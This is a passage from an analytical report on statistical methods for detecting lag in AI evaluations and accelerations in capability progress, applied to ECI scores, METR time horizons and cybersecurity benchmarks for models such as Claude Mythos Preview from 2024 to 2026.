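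## Statistical tests for lag and for a change in the rate of progress

Evaluators can tell how old a result is from its date, but they have to infer from the results themselves whether an evaluation is falling further behind or has missed an acceleration in progress. Whether the evaluation is behind and whether progress has sped up are separate questions, because a running average lags even when progress is steady, and a good evaluation can keep up when progress accelerates.

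Tests for a change in the rate of progress use only the measured levels. If those levels fall short of the true ones by a growing amount that makes accelerating progress look linear, as in the table at the start of the report, none of these tests can detect the acceleration. The checks on the evaluation therefore come first.

### Forecast errors that keep the same sign

If a statistical procedure keeps up with the results, its forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. A long run of forecasts that are too low suggests that the procedure is lagging.

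Epoch AI published the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Suppose an analyst fitted a straight line to the nine records up to May 2024 and used it to forecast the next record's score as of its release date, then added the actual score, refitted the line and repeated the process for each later record. The table uses Epoch AI's later estimates of the scores, and all figures are rounded.

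| Model | Forecast | ECI score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 132.9 | 136.4 | +3.6 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 136.0 | 142.3 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2025) | 140.4 | 144.0 | +3.6 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 141.5 | 146.8 | +5.3 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 144.0 | 148.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 146.5 | 150.0 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 148.8 | 150.3 | +1.5 |
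| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 150.3 | 154.0 | +3.7 |

All eight forecasts were too low, by 4 points on average. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. These errors aren't independent, because every forecast uses the same early scores. The list also includes only models that beat the previous record, which pushes the errors upwards. Even so, the line was clearly slow to adjust. After seven refits, its slope had risen only from 8.3 to 10.7 points a year, because the old records still counted as much as the new ones.

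Checking forecasts against new scores can only reveal a lag in the estimator. If the tasks have become too easy, the forecasts and the new scores miss the same gains, so the forecast errors may not reveal the problem.

### Tasks that no longer separate models

To find out whether the tasks are too easy, an evaluator can count how many the newest model almost always solves. Under the simple item response curve, the information a task provides about capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. If the model solves 80 tasks in a 100-task suite 99% of the time and the other 20 half the time, the suite is only as informative as 23 tasks that the model solves half the time.

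Anthropic reported this problem in its April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. In its tests of AI research skills, Anthropic stopped reporting tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models. When it placed its benchmarks and models on one scale, most of the benchmarks fell below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score less certain.

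Once models solve a high share of the tasks, a flat trend is weak evidence of a slowdown, though the high share doesn't prove that the current reading is too low.

### Comparing an old suite with a harder one

An evaluator with a harder suite can run the same models on both suites. If the old suite's ceiling is the problem, results should be similar for weaker models, but the harder suite should show larger gains for the strongest ones. If results differ for both weaker and stronger models, the suites probably measure somewhat different skills. METR's change of suite in January 2026 fits the second pattern better, since GPT-5's time horizon rose while GPT-4's fell.

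The comparison needs several models. If scores on each suite have a typical random error of 3 points, two scores for one model will typically differ by 4.2 points by chance. The difference between two measured gains has a typical error of 6 points, so a larger gain on the harder suite by one model is weak evidence of a ceiling.

### Feeding in a jump of known size

The most complete check is to simulate a history of model capability that includes a jump or acceleration, generate the scores those models would get, and run the scores through every step of the evaluation. Because the evaluator knows the true change, they can measure how much of it appears in the results, and when.

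On the earlier benchmark, for example, the grader marks 3% of questions wrong whatever the model answers. The evaluator doesn't correct for this, and smooths the resulting levels with a running average that moves 40% of the way towards each new result.

| | Jump from level 2 to 4 | Jump from level 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True gain | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gain after converting scores to levels | 1.23 | 0.78 |
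| Reported gain after one result | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Reported gain after three results | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The smoothing error shrinks toward zero as results arrive, but the loss from the faulty questions is permanent. With the higher starting point, the measured jump never exceeds 39% of the actual jump. Checking only the running average would have missed this permanent loss.

If the simulated models fail in ways that real models don't, the estimated loss will be wrong. Simulating several kinds of history is still useful, including one with no change in the rate of progress, which shows how often the procedure reports an acceleration that didn't happen.

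### Fitting a bend

To test whether progress itself has sped up, analysts usually fit a line with a bend:

level = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time and *T* is the breakpoint. The growth rate is *b* before the breakpoint and *b* + *c* after it. For each possible *T*, the analyst estimates the other three parameters by ordinary regression, then chooses the *T* that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

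Epoch AI applied this to the 17 records. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. Growth was 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The bent line scored better than a straight line on both AIC and BIC, which measure closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters.

To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times. The model with a bend scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular date or size.

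The estimated date also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Another Epoch AI analysis starts the faster trend in September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and estimates growth of 14 points a year for that trend, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If reasoning also brought a one-off jump, fitting two lines that must meet would put the breakpoint before the jump. With those slopes, a 4-point jump would move it six months earlier, to about March 2024.

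### Why searching for the date needs a stricter threshold

Searching thousands of possible break dates and keeping the one that fits best is more likely to fit random noise than testing a single date fixed in advance.

The usual 5% threshold for the test statistic is 3.84 when testing for a break in one coefficient at a known date. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for an unknown date. If the break can fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, the threshold for one coefficient is almost 9.

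Searching for the break date raises the threshold less when the two lines have to meet, because neighbouring dates produce nearly the same curve. With evenly spaced data and a search over the middle 80%, the threshold is about 6.8 by a standard approximation. An analyst who searched but kept the no-search threshold of 3.84 would find a false break in up to 23% of straight trends, instead of the intended 5%.

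Epoch AI's published AIC values imply a statistic of 9.2. After adjusting for the small sample, we would expect a straight trend to produce a bend this strong about 0.7% of the time if the date was chosen beforehand, and about 4% of the time if it was found by searching. There is still evidence of a bend after accounting for the search, but it is much weaker than the first figure suggests. Both figures assume independent errors and evenly spaced releases, but four of the 17 records fall between December 2021 and March 2022, when the score rose from 104 to 119. Epoch AI warns that some scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though it found that leaving out the early data didn't substantially change its conclusions.

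### Cumulative sums

A fitted bend describes the past. Someone who wants a prompt warning can use CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It adds up small deviations in one direction until they are too large to be plausible noise:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + gain − *k*)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The constant *k* is usually halfway between the normal gain and the gain the analyst wants to detect.

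Suppose capability normally grows by 10 points a quarter, each measured gain has a typical random error of 5 points, and the analyst wants to detect a rise in growth to 15 points a quarter. This gives *k* = 12.5. If the threshold is 15 and the acceleration starts in quarter 4, the calculation might go as follows.

| Quarter | Measured gain | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 |
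| 4 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 6 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 | 15.5 |

The alarm goes off in quarter 8, on the fifth result after growth sped up, even though no single gain was remarkable. With a threshold of 10, it would have gone off two quarters earlier, but false alarms would be more common.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay in detecting growth of 15 |
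|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 quarters | 2.6 quarters |
| 10 | 39 quarters | 4.4 quarters |
| 15 | 119 quarters | 6.4 quarters |
| 20 | 338 quarters | 8.3 quarters |

These averages assume that the errors are independent. A test can combine a delay of one or two quarters with only one false alarm in a generation only if the acceleration is large or the measurements are precise. If growth doubled to 20 points a quarter, a threshold of 15 would detect it in 2.6 quarters on average. If the random error doubled to 10 points, the analyst would have to raise the threshold to about 47 to keep false alarms equally rare, and detecting growth of 15 points a quarter would take about 16 quarters.

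### The probability that something has changed

CUSUM gives an alarm but not the probability that a change has occurred. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates that probability after each result. It assigns a probability to every possible run length *r*, the time since the last change. When a new result arrives, each run length either grows by one or drops to zero because a new period has begun. Run lengths that predicted the result well become more probable.

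*A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) summarizes how the method forecasts the next result:

P(next result) = Σ P(next result | *r*, results since the last change) × P(*r*)

The forecast is an average over run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Once a recent change becomes probable, the method gives little weight to results from before it. This reduces lag in the same way as starting a new rating for a new version of a model.

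In the same example, suppose that growth of 10 points a quarter is well established, that a new growth rate begins in one quarter out of 16 on average, and that new rates are typically within 10 points of the old one. After one, two and three consecutive gains of 20 points, the probability that the rate had changed would be 13%, 49% and 85%. If the analyst assumed one change in 40 quarters instead, the probability after the third gain would be 69%. With so few results, the answer depends on how common the analyst assumed such changes to be.

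### Trends that change gradually

CUSUM and the run-length method test for an abrupt change. In their summary of the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. A state-space model, such as the Kalman filter with a changing trend, allows the growth rate to change slightly with each result. An analyst can compare this model with a constant-growth version and examine the estimated growth rate and its margin of error over time.

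Letting the growth rate drift over time avoids choosing a break date, but the estimated growth rate lags too. If the filter has settled into Holt's method with both smoothing constants at 0.2, and growth rises from 10 to 15 points per result, the estimate takes six results to move halfway to the new rate. In a short series, the best-fitting amount of drift is often exactly zero even when growth has changed slowly, so a finding of constant growth may only mean that there are too few results to detect a change.

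### How quickly could the ECI method detect a doubling?

Ho and colleagues ran the fullest published test of this kind on simulated data. In their simulation, model capabilities rose at a steady rate and then accelerated, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. An example in their appendix has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% to 95%.

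They then estimated the models' true capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two lines to the estimates for the most capable models, without specifying the breakpoint in advance. They counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

With moderate noise, it detected a doubled rate within two to three months when all models sped up. Other conditions changed the delay:

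| Change in the simulation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Noise raised from 0.5 to 4 times the moderate level | Detection took 4.1 times as long on average |
| All models sped up instead of a quarter of them | Detection was 27% faster |
| Growth rose fourfold or eightfold instead of twofold | Little difference |
| No acceleration at all | False alarms in 38% of cases on average, from 14% to 54% |

The false-alarm rate, which depended on the noise and on how long the researchers observed the models, helps explain why detection was so fast. A slope fitted to a few months of data is very imprecise, so it will often look steep whether or not growth has changed. If models arrive at a constant rate, doubling the observation period cuts the slope's standard error by a factor of 2.8.

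The simulated evaluators also had more data than real ones. The appendix example has 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's data for December 2021 to December 2025 has about 37 a year. Only eight models set new ECI records in the 18 months after May 2024, roughly one every two months. A real warning after two or three months would be based on one or two new records.

Ho and colleagues also applied the procedure to real scores from 2023 onwards. It placed a breakpoint in spring 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio, 1.95, was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have flagged the clearest acceleration in the record. If the estimates scatter evenly around the truth, a threshold of 2 will miss about half of all true doublings on any one check. When the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about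 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

In a separate exercise, the researchers fitted a straight line to the data available at the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They had deliberately chosen the date least favourable to the forecast, just before reasoning models appeared.

### What does an alarm mean if 38% are false?

A false-alarm rate of 38% means that the procedure raises an alarm in 38% of histories with no acceleration. The share of alarms that are false is a different quantity, which also depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand and how often the procedure detects a real one.

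Suppose the test detects 90% of real accelerations. This figure is an assumption, because Ho and colleagues mainly report how long detection takes. If each period had a 10% chance of an acceleration, 100 out of 1,000 periods would have one, and 90 of those would trigger an alarm. Of the 900 periods without one, 342 (38%) would also trigger an alarm. So 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

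| Chance of an acceleration beforehand | Chance after an alarm (14% false-alarm rate) | Chance after an alarm (38%) | Chance after an alarm (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

At the average rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 2.4. That may justify a closer look, but an alarm alone is a poor reason to announce that the rate of progress has doubled. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and combining it with other evidence.

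The absence of an alarm would be more informative. It would lower the probability of acceleration from 30% to 6%, because the procedure rarely misses an acceleration under these assumptions. But if the benchmarks are too easy to measure the best models' gains, the detection rate is well below 90%, and the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence against acceleration.

A second alarm from an independent method with the same error rates would raise a 10% chance to 38%. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024. But the two measures cover many of the same models and both rely heavily on programming tasks, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent measures would be.

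### Applications in 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried a method that doesn't depend on one breakpoint. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. The curves included a straight line, a line with a bend, an exponential, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead. A curve that bends to fit noise does badly on this test because that noise doesn't recur in later data.

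The separate lines did best on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may have put less effort into these tasks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

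Anthropic applied the two-line method to its own version of the ECI in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. It placed the break at each of the three preceding models in turn, and the ratio of growth after the break to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

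The range is wide because so few models follow the break. If the period after the break is short, we also can't distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth. Suppose the trend is 15 points a year and one model, released two months after its predecessor, scores 6 points above it. The gain between those two models is 8.5 points, which is a rate of 51 points a year and a ratio of 3.4 to the trend. If growth then continues at the old pace, the rate measured over the year after the predecessor's release is 21 points and the ratio is 1.4. We need results from later models to tell whether the higher pace has lasted.

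Anthropic also repeated the fit with groups of benchmarks and models removed. For each earlier release, it re-estimated the whole index using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks.

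Anthropic uses the test mainly to rule out the possibility that AI is accelerating general progress, which can't be true if progress hasn't accelerated. If the test does find an acceleration, one can't infer the cause from the slope, and Anthropic attributed this bend to human research. Its own chart of benchmark difficulty weakens the case for ruling out AI's effect when no acceleration appears, because an index with few tests at the newest model's level could miss one.

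### Which models, and on which scale?

More sophisticated statistics can't make up for a shortage of frontier models. The 17 records also provide less information than 17 independent results would, because successive models share training methods and a benchmark that favours one company's model often favours its successor. If the correlation between neighbouring errors were 0.5, the 17 records would provide about as much information about the trend as six independent ones. The usual margins of error would then be too narrow, and tests would more often find breaks that aren't there.

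Another problem with keeping only record scores is that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of models tested. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, the highest score among five equally capable models will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the highest among 20 will be 3.7 points too high. Testing 20 models instead of five would therefore raise the record by an average of 1.4 points even if AI had not improved. More frequent releases can have a similar effect on a fitted slope, so Epoch AI also repeated its 2026 comparison with daily values interpolated between releases.

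Tests for a change in the rate of progress can also depend on access to unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. The choice of comparison period matters as much. METR found faster progress at Anthropic in 2026 but, according to Infobae, cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the ratio of recent to earlier growth even if the recent results are unchanged.

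All these tests treat a straight line as no change, so their results depend on the scale. A two-line fit to time horizons in hours would find a strong break even if the doubling time had never changed. An analyst has to choose the scale before looking for a breakpoint and then check whether the break remains on other reasonable scales.

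## How the measures responded to fast gains from 2024 to 2026

AI capabilities rose unusually fast in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived; in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview; and inside Anthropic over the year to October 2026. Several measures covered each gain, and they often gave conflicting results.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI, 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. The best models without reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so this gain equalled just over a year of their progress. The full o1 added another 6 points in December.

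Nobody could see the index scores at the time because Epoch AI had not yet built the index. In the year after the worst-case forecast date that Ho and colleagues chose, progress slightly exceeded their straight line, and every model that set a record was a reasoning model.

The size of the miss depends on the data used to fit the line. The previous section's straight line, fitted to nine records up to May 2024, rises by 8.3 points a year. Extended to August 2025, it gives a frontier score of about 140, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. The shortfall equals about eight months of progress at the later pace of 14 points a year.

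The error was in the forecast, since the new models' scores showed the gain as soon as someone calculated them. METR's time horizons also kept up fairly well. METR added DeepSeek-R1 to its record 45 days after release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 39 days and o3 on the day it came out. METR's March 2025 paper, published six months after o1-mini's release, had already raised the possibility of faster growth. Ho and colleagues describe that possible change as a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four.

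Someone who relied on MMLU would have missed the change, because the leading models were already close to its ceiling. Following only models without reasoning would also have hidden most of it. GPT-4.5, the best of those models, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below o1's score from two months earlier.

WeirdML, the set of machine-learning tasks on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is harder to interpret. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. A straight trend line on other tasks may therefore accurately reflect slower progress.

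The label "reasoning models" also makes the cause of the gain seem clearer than it is. Over the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning (training on the results of a model's own attempts) and let models use more computing power for each answer, so part of the gain may have come from the extra computing power.

### Mythos Preview and two capability indexes

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks to the public method, also showed this leap. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the scores as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's chart. The two models came out two months apart, and a gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months.

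Todd, however, reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview near the trend on the public ECI. Epoch AI hadn't published a score for the model, and the estimate of about 161 was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it was not independent evidence.

The two results are compatible because they compare Mythos Preview with different models. A straight line fitted to the public records from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro reaches about 159 on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A model at 161 on that date was about two months ahead of the industry's trend. Opus 4.6 had been between 1 and 2 points below that line, so part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, as Todd suggested.

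A mistake in Anthropic's scale also exaggerated the gain. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points. According to AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic accidentally gave that value to the stronger October version, which has the same name, and corrected the error when it released Opus 4.7. Todd notes that this made Anthropic's numbers too high. If the mistake only stretched the scale, it exaggerated gains in points but didn't change the ratio between two growth rates.

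That ratio was already uncertain because so few models came after the break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, adds that few models and evaluations linked the company's internal results to the public ones. Having few links makes it harder to place a new model on the shared scale.

### A time horizon beyond the tasks

AB Statistical Consulting used Anthropic's index to predict Mythos Preview's time horizons before METR published any. On earlier models, the index explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The firm predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR's longest task took people 30 hours, so the firm warned that METR might not be able to confirm the 40.3-hour prediction.

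METR added the model on 8 May, 31 days after the announcement, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the chart's new high point at about 16 hours. The table uses version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days to compare that figure and the prediction with Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours.

| Mythos Preview's 50% horizon | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Equivalent progress at the earlier pace |
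|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.4 | 1.8 months |
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 7.5 months |

A 16-hour horizon would mean that progress had continued at its usual pace, while a 40-hour horizon would mean that the pace had almost quadrupled. METR couldn't tell from its tasks which figure was closer to the truth.

METR also labelled the model it tested as an early version. If the released version was stronger, the measurement would have understated its ability even with a perfect set of tasks.

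Marcus objects that the chart had reached its limit only at 50% success, which he considers a low standard. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. He is right that an 80% horizon could have given a better comparison, since the predicted 5.5 hours was well within the suite's range. But a stricter threshold would not have shown whether the 50% horizon was 16 hours or 40. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

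Marcus also thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters. If so, comparing old and new models with the same tools would show a smaller gain. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic withheld the details of the research behind the improvement.

### What the hacking benchmarks missed

The clearest example of a ceiling hiding part of Mythos Preview's gain comes from cybersecurity. Some observers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons for the apparent tie.

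Many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, and some evaluators had tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. In April, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Most measure exploit development, which means finding a way to use a known flaw to make software do something unauthorised. Two of the benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were new and harder. On this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

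The harder tests had ceilings too. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws make that possible. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. This correction turns a raw score of 50% into 77%, an increase of 1.2 units on the log-odds scale. The conclusions were similar for any assumed ceiling of at least 50%.

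Models also scored differently on tests of complete attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

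The model initially failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this wasn't evidence of weakness with such equipment, because the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems earlier in the attack. Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the first result would have understated what the released model could do.

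Hard tests were already scarce before Mythos Preview. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team considered the benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported his comments in July. At that point, US agencies had less than a month to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, and the testing company Irregular had released a more realistic benchmark only in late June.

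Even realistic simulations can become too easy. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI expected that such networks would soon stop distinguishing the best models, so it planned to add monitoring and defences.

### Did some measures lag, or was the jump narrow?

In exploit development, the gap between models was wider on harder tests, as expected if a score ceiling on the easier tests had hidden part of it. The early comparisons therefore understated Mythos Preview's lead, partly because of ceilings and partly because evaluators had tested an old version.

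Evidence for a broad jump is much weaker. Claude Fable 5, a generally available model of the same class, came out in June and scored 162.5 on the public ECI. The straight line from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro reaches about 161 by then, so Fable 5 was about one month ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from nearly two months behind to four months ahead. A general lead of seven months is unlikely, unless the index has too few hard benchmarks and the interval doesn't reflect that.

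Different mixes of tasks may explain part of the contrast. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step computer tasks, while high scores on the public index depend more on mathematics. A jump in coding ability would then raise Anthropic's index more, without either index being wrong.

The evidence doesn't settle how much AI models have improved at finding software flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public, unsaturated benchmark of this skill, so it looked at reports of flaws in real software. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so greater spending could have produced much of that rise.

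The security startup AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Other organisations were more impressed, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

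The jump could also have been temporary. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was a much larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that it didn't break the trend after accounting for the increase in size. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was back on Anthropic's old trend. Deciding whether the pace had changed required results from later models.

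### A year of faster progress at Anthropic

METR had such results for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which put recent growth on Anthropic's index at 1.9 times the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is a judgement based on all the evidence. As quoted by thezvi, the range applies to "well-specified tasks" and compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

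Until later models arrived, a one-time jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results almost as well as a lasting increase in pace. The table assumes an old pace of 15 points a year. It compares the total gains since October 2025 if Anthropic had made one extra 6-point jump in April 2026 with the gains if its pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025.

| Date | Old pace | Old pace plus one step | 1.9 times the old pace |
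|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| July 2026 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| October 2026 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 28.5 |

The two explanations' predictions differ by less than a point in April, which is smaller than the error in a single score, and by 7.5 points in October. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October, when the predictions diverge, so they are evidence against a single step even though they raised the estimated ratio only slightly.

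Anthropic judged in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of its research, but lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Two of the three unreleased models may also have been unfinished at the time, so the company's caution could reflect missing results as well as the limits of its tests.

### What outsiders can check

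Outsiders can't run the unreleased models or inspect Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but they can compare its released models on the public ECI. The growth rates below use the best available scores from Epoch AI's list at the start and end of each period.

| Models | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.7 |
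| All companies' released models | 14.8 points a year | 18.2 points a year | 1.2 |

Anthropic's acceleration is visible in public data too, although its size is uncertain. Fable 5's 90% interval alone allows a ratio between 1.4 and 2.1. Ending the period in July with Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, would reduce the ratio to 1.4.

The frontier as a whole sped up much less than Anthropic did. Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind OpenAI's in early October 2025, and by June 2026 its best model held the record. Some of Anthropic's faster progress was therefore catching up, so its ratio doesn't apply to the whole industry. The public scores also exclude any unreleased models that Anthropic and its competitors were using internally.

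The public data can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, but that other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025. Cotra, who considers the assessment a major warning, argues that AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double overall progress. She separates growth in training compute from improvements in algorithms.

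If computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to AI progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported.

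The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, but Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true figure was about 1.6. If staff exaggerated the later gain by the same factor, the true gain would be about fivefold. Under Cotra's simpler formula, without the adjustment for harder ideas, a fivefold gain would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast, compared with 2.2 times for a twelvefold gain. Both results fall within METR's range, so the survey supports an acceleration but doesn't narrow down its size.

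The parts that Anthropic redacted from the full report, which ran to about 100 pages, may contain the strongest evidence about the cause of the current acceleration. They include METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress. METR had roughly 15 staff interviews and detailed data on training, computing and algorithms, although Anthropic withheld a few items from it too.

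METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. NDTV reports that its researchers also disagreed among themselves. But thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

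Sceptics can also object that the baseline period was slow and that the index relies on tasks that are easy to check. The measured acceleration stands despite these objections, but they limit what can be concluded from it about AI progress in general. There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but the claim that AI was the main cause depends largely on trusting METR.

The table summarises the three episodes. Delays run from the change, or from the model's announcement, to the published reading.

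| Episode | Measure | Reading | Delay | Likely cause of the gap or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Straight-line ECI forecast | About 10 points too low for GPT-5 | Not applicable | Assumed that the old pace would continue |
| Reasoning models | METR's time horizon | Possibly faster growth | 6 months | Few models after the change |
| Reasoning models | MMLU | Little change | Never showed the gain | Ceiling |
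| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's index | About 6 months of progress in 2 | None | Size uncertain because of too few hard benchmarks |
| Mythos Preview | METR's 50% time horizon | About 16 hours, at the limit of reliable measurement | 1 month | Too few long tasks; early version tested |
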